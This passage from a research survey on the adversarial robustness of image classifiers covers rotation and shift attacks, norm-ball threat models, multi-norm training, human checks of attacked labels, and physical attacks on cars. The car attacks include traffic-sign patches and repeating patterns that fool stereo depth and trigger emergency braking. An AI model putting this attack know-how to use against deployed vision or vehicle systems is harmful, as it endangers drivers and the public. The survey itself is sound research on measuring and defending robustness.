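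Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce clean accuracy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Suppose the images fall into separate families, each containing transformed versions of one picture, all with the same label. If a classifier gives different answers within a family, we can replace them all with the answer that has the lowest loss. This does not raise the clean loss, and no transformation within the family can change the answer. The argument does not apply to norm balls, because the balls around neighbouring images overlap and so don't form separate families.

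The theorem assumes that the attacker stays within a family, but the grid can add 30° to an image that is already tilted. Worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised clean accuracy on house numbers from 95.48% to 96.13% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 90.41%. House numbers fit the theorem's assumptions more closely because they appear at many angles in the original photographs.

Another approach is to train a separate network to estimate the rotation and shift so that the defender can undo them. Yang and colleagues report up to 84.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method, but they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's true transformation and applied the remainder to the original image. A real defender wouldn't have the true transformation or the original image. When they transformed the attacked image back instead, accuracy was at most 44.88%, partly because the second transformation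 lost more of the picture.

### Why one-pixel shifts change predictions

Convolutional networks can change their prediction when an image shifts by a single pixel, even though they apply the same filters everywhere in the image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six of them on 1,000 ImageNet images, moving each image by one pixel without searching for a damaging shift. When they shrank the image and placed it on a black background, the predicted class changed for up to 30% of images. When they instead cropped a larger photograph, as in training, the rate for the same architectures was between 5% and 14%.

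One cause is subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its outputs, such as every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps only the outputs at even positions, a feature at position 10 produces a response but one at position 11 does not. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in the study, subsamples by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so only one in 3,600 shifts is certain to leave its output unchanged.

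The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to explain why this is not enough in a neural network. Blurring a single spike of height 1 with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the spike's position. Both add up to 8, so a layer that sums the outputs gives the same result. But if the next unit subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the totals are 0 and 1, so the nonlinearity restores the dependence on position that the blur removed. In networks with added blurring, shifting a small image on a black background by one pixel still changed about 15% of predictions.

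The other cause is bias in the training photographs. People tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it, so most ImageNet pictures of a Tibetan terrier are close-ups of the face. Random crops during training teach the network to ignore shifts only in pictures framed this way. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the prediction for test images very similar to the training images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar.

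Azulay and Weiss also found that the augmentation Engstrom and colleagues recommend made networks on CIFAR-10 more stable mainly for image sizes and backgrounds like those used in training. The difference between black and mirrored borders in Engstrom and colleagues' own results suggests the same limit.

### Building invariance into the network

A network without subsampling avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the same design with subsampling, and its predictions never changed when they shifted an image on a black background. However, every layer has to process the image at full resolution, which they consider impractical for large images.

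Later designs keep subsampling but guarantee the same output under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a camera moves, however, new scenery enters the frame. Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated camera movement in *Lost in Translation* by taking slightly different crops of a larger photograph. They tested AFC, a network guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, alongside large pretrained models such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP.

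The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet images for which no shift of the given size changed the network's output. For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used the network's internal representation to find which of 1,300 other images was most similar to each image, and checked whether the match stayed the same after the shift.

| Network | Accuracy | Same class, 1 pixel | Same class, 9 pixels | Same match, 1 pixel |
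|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 86.45% | 69.78% | 46.33% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 85.37% | 65.25% | 57.01% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 94.35% | 85.65% | 65.58% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 93.45% | 84.16% | 62.42% |
| AFC | 74.91% | 97.28% | 87.67% | 89.77% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.43% | 98.78% | 89.45% | 95.14% |

AFC's guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, but AFC was also the most stable of the unmodified networks under realistic shifts. DINOv2 was more accurate, but an attacker who could move the camera by one pixel could change its predicted class for about one image in fifteen. Its internal representation was even less stable than its predictions, which matters when other systems use the representation for search or comparison.

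Crop selection, Shifman and Weiss's own defence, needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the image using only the pixels inside that crop, then classifies only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, most crops still appear somewhere in the image with exactly the same pixels, so the highest-scoring crop is usually the same. Even a score computed with a fixed random filter works, because the method only has to choose the same crop again, not find the object. For DINOv2, the best version lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

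Transformers have similar problems with shifts because they divide the image into patches at fixed positions. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer designed to be invariant even to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. This model was more robust to both shifted crops and fractional shifts than four other transformers of roughly similar size.

To handle rotations, designers use equivariant networks, whose internal features rotate with the image. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares one with an ordinary network on 100 ImageNet classes. Training the ordinary network on rotations of up to 180° lowered its accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. Its accuracy still varied between 85.00% and 86.50% across the four quarter-turn orientations, while the equivariant network's stayed between 88.44% and 88.58%.

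However, stability under quarter turns does not guarantee stability under small rotations. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues tested an equivariant network built for quarter turns, shifts and reflections. Trained without rotated images, it scored only 16.85% under their grid attack, compared with 9.52% for an ordinary network. Trained with them, it scored 71.64%, slightly less than the 73.50% for an ordinary network trained with random rotations and the penalty for changed predictions.

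### Certificates for rotations and shifts

Certifying robustness to whole-pixel shifts is easy because there are only 49 shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and running a deterministic network on all of them proves whether an image is robust. Angles vary continuously, so testing the 31 angles in Engstrom and colleagues' grid doesn't prove robustness to the angles in between.

A bound on how fast the network's output changes with angle can cover the gaps between tested angles. Suppose the correct class's lead over every other class changes by at most $K$ per degree. If the tested angles are 2° apart, every rotation in the range is within 1° of one of them, so a lead greater than $K$ at every tested angle proves that the network classifies the whole range correctly. Finding a small enough $K$ is hard because even a slight rotation can considerably change pixel values near a sharp edge.

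Randomised smoothing offers another route, with noise added to the angle instead of the pixel values. The classifier rotates the image by random angles drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common prediction. If the attacker has already rotated the image by α, the total rotation still has the same distribution, except that its mean is α. The argument behind the ℓ2 certificate then guarantees the prediction whenever

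$$|\alpha| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class. With σ = 15° and $p_A$ = 95%, the guarantee extends to 24.7°. Covering the full 30° would require $p_A$ to be at least 97.7%.

This assumes that rotating an image by 10° and then by 20° is the same as rotating it by 30°. That is only approximately true for digital images, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again and may cut off more of the corners. A valid certificate has to account for this difference.

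Engstrom and colleagues' voting method looks similar, but it can't certify robustness to the attacks they studied. It samples angles uniformly between −15° and 15° around the image it receives. After a 30° attack, the samples cover 15° to 45° relative to the original image. This range doesn't overlap with the original one, so the votes on the original image guarantee nothing about the votes on the attacked one. For a rotation of α degrees without translation, a fraction α/30 of the new range lies outside the original, so a top class with 90% of the votes is guaranteed to keep its majority only for rotations below 12°.

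Shifman and Weiss prove a guarantee for crop selection that holds on average over images, so it does not certify any particular image. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, it survives every one-pixel shift about 91% of the time.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to shifts and rotations. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model of this kind, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. A single shift changed its answer 6.2% of the time, and a single rotation 12.2%. At least one of the shifts they tried changed the answer for about 17% of images, and the figure for rotations was almost the same.

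Average accuracy would hide most of this because the changes in each direction nearly cancel out. In their count of answers that changed under shifts, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. An attacker can choose the transformation for each image and keep only the changes from right to wrong.

Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable. In Shifman and Weiss's tests of image classifiers, however, the large version of ConvNeXt was more stable than the small one, keeping its prediction under every one-pixel shift for 94.35% of images compared with 89.79%. Neither study searched rotations as thoroughly as Engstrom and colleagues did. Wani and colleagues applied a fixed set of transformations, so a grid search would probably change more answers.

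## Where the norm ball and human judgement disagree

Researchers use a norm ball as a stand-in for the changes that don't alter what a picture shows. But the ball leaves out rotations and many other changes that people would ignore, and it can include changes that turn one object into another.

### Robust in one norm only

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) compares several models under three norms, including the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Another is an ordinary network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Two more are versions of the paper's own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best reproduces the image.

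| Network | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The ℓ∞-trained network was weaker than the ordinary one against ℓ0 attacks. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls overlap less than their sizes suggest, since an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 lets the attacker turn two pixels from black to white and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 does not.

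Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trace the weakness to the thresholds in the network's first layer. An attacker who can change a few black pixels by more than 0.3 gets past these thresholds, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero and doesn't reveal this. This gradient masking hid much of the problem in Schott and colleagues' tests, where an iterative ℓ2 attack that followed gradients left 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, left 37%.

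The ABS figures are also upper bounds, and may be loose. Each ABS prediction searches thousands of candidate images, so an attacker cannot easily compute a gradient. Schott and colleagues designed an attack for this structure but acknowledged that the missing gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy.

### Why the norms can conflict

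Some of the conflict between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh studied Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, which have one strong feature and many weak ones. In the earlier example, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse all 10,000 weak features but barely move the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but would need a total change of about 300 to cancel the weak ones.

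A classifier can resist the first attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier on these data can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, the same as always guessing one class. They proved a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts. Photographs are much more complicated, so only experiments can show how severe the conflict is in practice.

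### Training against several norms

The simplest way to train for several norms is to attack each training image in every norm and train on the most damaging result. Tramèr and Boneh did this on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. Networks trained for one norm each reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1. If the two goals did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2% against an attacker who picks the better norm for each image. The best network trained for both norms reached 61.1% on this test, and the ℓ∞-trained network reached 16.4%.

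In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the norms within a single attack. At every step, it tries the steepest move under each norm, projects each result into that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. An image counts in the last column only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

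| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Most damaging of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Combined attack | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, training on the combined attack lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.2 points, but tripled accuracy against all attacks. The loss was much larger on MNIST, where ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 90.3% to 62.7% while accuracy against all attacks rose from 3.7% to 58.4%. The ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network was not robust even to ℓ1 perturbations. It resisted the gradient attack used in training but not attacks that rely on predicted labels, which is another sign of gradient masking.

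Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that routes each image among several expert subnetworks. Its accuracy against all three norms is 39.65% on 100 ImageNet classes and 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 35.84% and 15.21% for the combined attack from 2019. *S2O* (2026) adds a training penalty based on statistics of the network's weights and reports the best combined accuracy for CIFAR-10 at two sets of perturbation budgets. AdvXL's gains under ℓ1 and ℓ2 suggest that scale may matter as much as the choice of attacks.

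Even a network that resists each attack separately may fail when an attacker mixes them. Suppose the attacker uses a share β of one perturbation budget and 1 − β of another. Against a linear classifier, the mixture of two norm-bounded attacks lowers the score by a weighted average of the two full attacks' effects, so it can't do better than the stronger one. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy further, from 61.1% to 58.0%, though Tramèr and Boneh describe the mixture as no stronger than the separate attacks. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

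### Attacks that training did not include

A defender can't train against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, imitated this situation by testing networks on six attacks that their training had left out:

- an ℓ1 attack;
- smooth warping of the image;
- changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores;
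- artificial fog;
- artificial snow;
- Gabor noise, which covers the image with striped patterns.

The attacker uses gradients to choose the position of the fog, or the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, that does the most damage. Random fog and snow had little effect, and light snow chosen by the attacker exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

To compare attacks of different strengths, Kang and colleagues added up a network's accuracy at six strengths of an attack and expressed the sum as a percentage of the total for the best networks trained against that attack. A network that scores 50 is therefore half as accurate overall as those networks. The table shows some of their results on 100 ImageNet classes, with the average score for the six attacks in the last column.

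| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

ℓ∞ training helped against unforeseen attacks up to a point. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 then improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost 5. Anyone who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would have chosen the less generally robust network. ℓ2 training did better, though it gave little protection against fog. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to it doubled the computation for almost no gain.

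Training without attacks also helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the unforeseen score of one ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. Training another network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scores remain far below those of adversarially trained networks.

The test suite in a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. A longer list covers more of what an attacker might try, but every attack still needs a size limit. Kang and colleagues set their upper limits at the strength where accuracy became very low or the images began to confuse people, so the strongest versions may sometimes obscure the object.

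### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, arise without an attacker, so tests sample them at random instead of searching for the worst case. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training makes networks more accurate under noise and blur but less accurate under fog and reduced contrast. They attribute this to the networks relying less on fine detail, which noise and blur disturb, and more on broad patterns of brightness, which fog disturbs.

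An average over many corruptions can hide such losses. For example, Mouton and colleagues found an advantage for adversarial training on corrupted tissue slides, but that result combines several kinds of damage. Tramèr and Boneh cite studies of ordinary corruptions in which no classifier was the most accurate under every corruption. A norm-bounded score is therefore a poor substitute for testing a system on the corruptions it will meet in use.

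### Budgets large enough to change the object

At the other extreme, a large enough ball contains changes that a classifier should not ignore. For example, the ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 mentioned earlier lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and a classifier can give that rectangle only one label.

The same conflict arises at smaller budgets if two images of different classes are at most 2ε apart. The image halfway between them lies in both balls, and no single label is correct for both. The closest pair from different classes that Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 was 0.21 apart, so the conflict begins at about 27/255, more than three times the standard budget.

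However, that calculation includes only images in the dataset. A picture of a horse may start to look like a dog long before it is halfway to any of the dataset's dog photographs, so researchers have to ask people when the object appears to change.

### Networks that keep the old answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small changes that give an MNIST digit a new label in people's eyes. For ℓ0, they proceeded as follows:

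1. They took a test digit and looked through training digits of other classes, which they also rotated, shifted, sheared and resized.
2. They chose the one that differed from the test digit in the fewest pixels.
3. They divided the differing pixels into clusters and tried applying different combinations of clusters to the test digit.
4. They used a generative model to pick the combination that looked most like a digit of the new class.

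Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For ℓ∞, Tramèr and colleagues moved each digit as far towards a digit of another class as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. People labelled nearly all the unaltered digits unanimously, so ordinary disagreement can't explain the results.

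| Limit | Method | Changes that gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Robust networks usually kept the old label. On the successful automatic changes with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. These percentages come from small sets of images, but every robust network that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary one under both norms.

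One of the networks had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that budget, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, but in these cases the right answer had changed.

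A network can do well on the test set without using the features that define the class, because other features also predict the label there. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. Suppose the true class is the sign of a feature that equals +0.5 or −0.5, and a second feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class in 99% of the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. But an attacker with that budget can change the true class by moving the first feature slightly more than 0.5, and the classifier's answer will stay the same.

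Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. Networks trained with a smaller budget of 0.2 also agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on changes of 0.3 or more.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of budget can make the norm ball match human judgement. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length is invisible. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple, while under a smaller budget a network can count as robust even if it fails on the noise.

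The example shows that ℓ2 is a poor measure of meaning, but a distance of 19 is far above the ℓ2 budgets of 2 or 3 that researchers commonly test on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite also used large changes, of 25/255 or more in ℓ∞, so they provide little evidence about whether people's labels change at 8/255.

### People and the record CIFAR-10 network

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the standard budget. Their record CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked versions of these images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

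The team members averaged about 64% on the successfully attacked images, about 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. Their widely quoted accuracy of 90.46% covers all 10,000 images and assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the attack failed. GPT-4 scored 44.12% on the successfully attacked images, or 85.31% across all 10,000 under the same assumption.

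Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly. The 727 images that met neither condition were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

These images can make a benchmark understate how well a network performs. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog to people and the network labels it "dog", the benchmark counts an error. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, so a classifier that always agreed with these participants would score at most about 93%. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

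The problem probably grows as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made by attacking robust networks fool people more often than images made by attacking ordinary ones. The problem may also harm training. In one example, the ten-step PGD attack used in training made a horse look partly like a dog, but the network was still trained to label the image "horse".

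The human study tested three people from one research team, too few to establish how people in general would answer. They also got about 11% of the original images wrong, so nearly a third of their errors might have occurred without an attack. On the other hand, AutoAttack designed the changes to fool the network, not the participants. An attacker who could search for each person's mistakes would presumably do more damage, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy in the usual sense. It could be close to the scaling law's 90% ceiling by coincidence.

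The corrected score has a further bias. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. AutoAttack stops when the network's prediction differs from the original label, and it does not search for images whose true class has changed while the prediction has stayed the same. Tramèr and colleagues found failures of this kind on MNIST. Counting such failures would lower the score, but nobody knows by how much at 8/255.

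### Better measures of similarity

Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify invalid images and removing them from the benchmark. This is practical for one network, but attacks on another network would produce different images, which people would have to check again. Permanently removing the original images would also discard any valid attacks on them.

Another proposal is to replace norms with a perceptual distance, which would be small for images that look similar to people and large for images that look different. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one, in which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, a program could store one labelled example per class and classify every new image without error by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely,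 a perfect classifier would provide a suitable distance, equal to 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

The proof requires a distance that places every dog closer to every other dog than to any cat, which is more than a threat model needs. A threat model only needs a distance that works for small changes to a particular image, so an imperfect perceptual distance could still be much better than a norm.

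A more practical objection is that the best perceptual distances are usually computed by neural networks. An attacker who searches for the most damaging change within a learned distance may find one that is small by that measure but looks large to people. We need to know in how many of the attacked images people still see the original object to interpret the near-zero accuracy that Kassis and colleagues' perceptual attack produced.

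*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends norms because they make the threat model mathematically explicit, even though neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ matches human perception. Anyone can quickly check whether an image is within the budget, and two laboratories will get the same answer. This is a good reason to keep using norms for comparisons, provided the budgets are small enough that labels rarely change. That condition is no longer clearly met near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the share of test images with doubtful labels is several times larger than the gaps between the leading networks.

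## What robust accuracy says about systems in use

Suppose a vendor tells a buyer that an image classifier has 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The buyer can infer that the classifier classified 70% of the test images correctly under all four of AutoAttack's known attacks, and that a better attack might lower the figure. This does not mean that 70% of attacks on the product will fail, because attackers can often choose which image to start from. If 30% of images are vulnerable and the attacker has five to choose from, the chance that at least one will work is 83%. An attacker who has the model's weights can find out which one before submitting anything.

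Some attackers don't need a perturbation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is more vulnerable to this attack than the same network with ordinary training, because it gets about 1 unaltered image in 8 wrong, compared with about 1 in 21.

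Which network is better therefore depends on how many inputs come from an attacker who follows the benchmark's rules. Let $C$ be clean accuracy and $A$ accuracy under attack, with subscripts for the robust and ordinary networks. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall if the attacker's share of inputs exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{ord}} - C_{\text{rob}}}{(C_{\text{ord}} - C_{\text{rob}}) + (A_{\text{rob}} - A_{\text{ord}})}$$

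The threshold is 26% for the two networks that Hou and Liu tested. It is under 2% when the 2024 record model is compared with an ordinary network that has 95% clean accuracy and no robustness. More data and larger networks have made robust training much easier to justify. Both thresholds could be too low, since a stronger attack would reduce $A_{\text{rob}}$. The formula counts every mistake equally, but a spam filter does more harm by blocking an important email than by letting one advertisement through.

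### Few attackers need an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they have to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable | none found |
| The content must survive | an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate cropping |
| The input must not look suspicious | a banned person who wears a disguise to get past cameras and guards |
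| The input must still do its job | spam or malware |
| Nothing | a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found none. That is the case closest to a small norm ball. Subtlety can help an attacker avoid being caught, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones.

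Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by changing only background pixels at least three pixels away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also caused misclassifications by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. A larger norm bound would not solve this problem, because a ball big enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

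*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar view after examining deployed systems with millions of users. Most of the relevant attackers could not make small changes to the model's input, and they did not have to keep their changes small. Many of the weaknesses came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

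### What attackers have done so far

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples in actual crime and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

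These samples can't settle the question, because a successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, and the page would then not appear among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove attackers never use gradients. The stronger part of their argument is about the effort an attack takes. Most research measures this by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

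*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detection systems, since outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and the systems are not built to answer their queries. But attackers can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers could try random changes and keep the best one, much as Square Attack does with images.

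The evidence may also be changing. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that a hacker covered a car in a wrap that stopped Flock's surveillance cameras from recognising it as a car.

### The case for keeping the norm ball

Defenders of norm-bounded tests argue that these tests set a well-defined minimum, since a model that fails when only small changes are allowed will also fail when a wider range is allowed. This holds only if the attacker can make every change within the norm bound. Someone who uploads image files can do so, but someone who can only put stickers on a sign cannot, because a printer and a camera cannot reproduce most of those changes.

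Another reply is that small perturbations are worth studying even if no attacker uses them. If a change that people can't see alters a model's answer, the model must be using the image differently from people. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce FGSM and is one of Gilmer's co-authors, defends work on small perturbations as basic research on these grounds. He also disagrees with the other co-authors about the test set attack, because for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM picks only one point in each norm ball, but that point fools most undefended models.

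Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution might generalise, and that by 2018 the solutions did not seem to generalise. In the results described earlier, ℓ2 training helped considerably against attacks left out of training, but ℓ∞ training gave almost no protection against rotations. A regulator could therefore treat a norm-bounded score as some evidence about similar attacks, but would still need to test the attacks that matter for the product.

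### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A physical attack has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a research classifier output the attacker's chosen label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that adversarial signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

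In a broader test, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used patches to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four popular car models. They designed the patches on public substitute models and transferred them to the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

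One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attacker has to succeed every time the car might detect it. If a patch works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the patch hides it on only 12% of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Over the same 20 chances, a fake sign that fools the detector only 10% of the time will register on 88% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

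A model's robust accuracy can make the whole system look less or more secure than it is. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could still fail to affect the car's driving.

### Attacks on depth and on whole vehicles

Some of the most effective recent attacks on vehicles need no machine learning. A stereo camera estimates distance from how far an object shifts between two views. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, their focal length is $f$ pixels and the object shifts by $d$ pixels, its distance is

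$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With cameras 12 cm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 12 metres away shifts by 7 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 4 or 10 pixels, which would place the object 21 or 8.4 metres away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to control this kind of error. On one commercial camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving system. Deep-learning models that estimate depth were also vulnerable. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected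 a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Ordinary striped objects such as fences can cause the same mistake, according to the same article, so the flaw is a safety problem even without an attacker.

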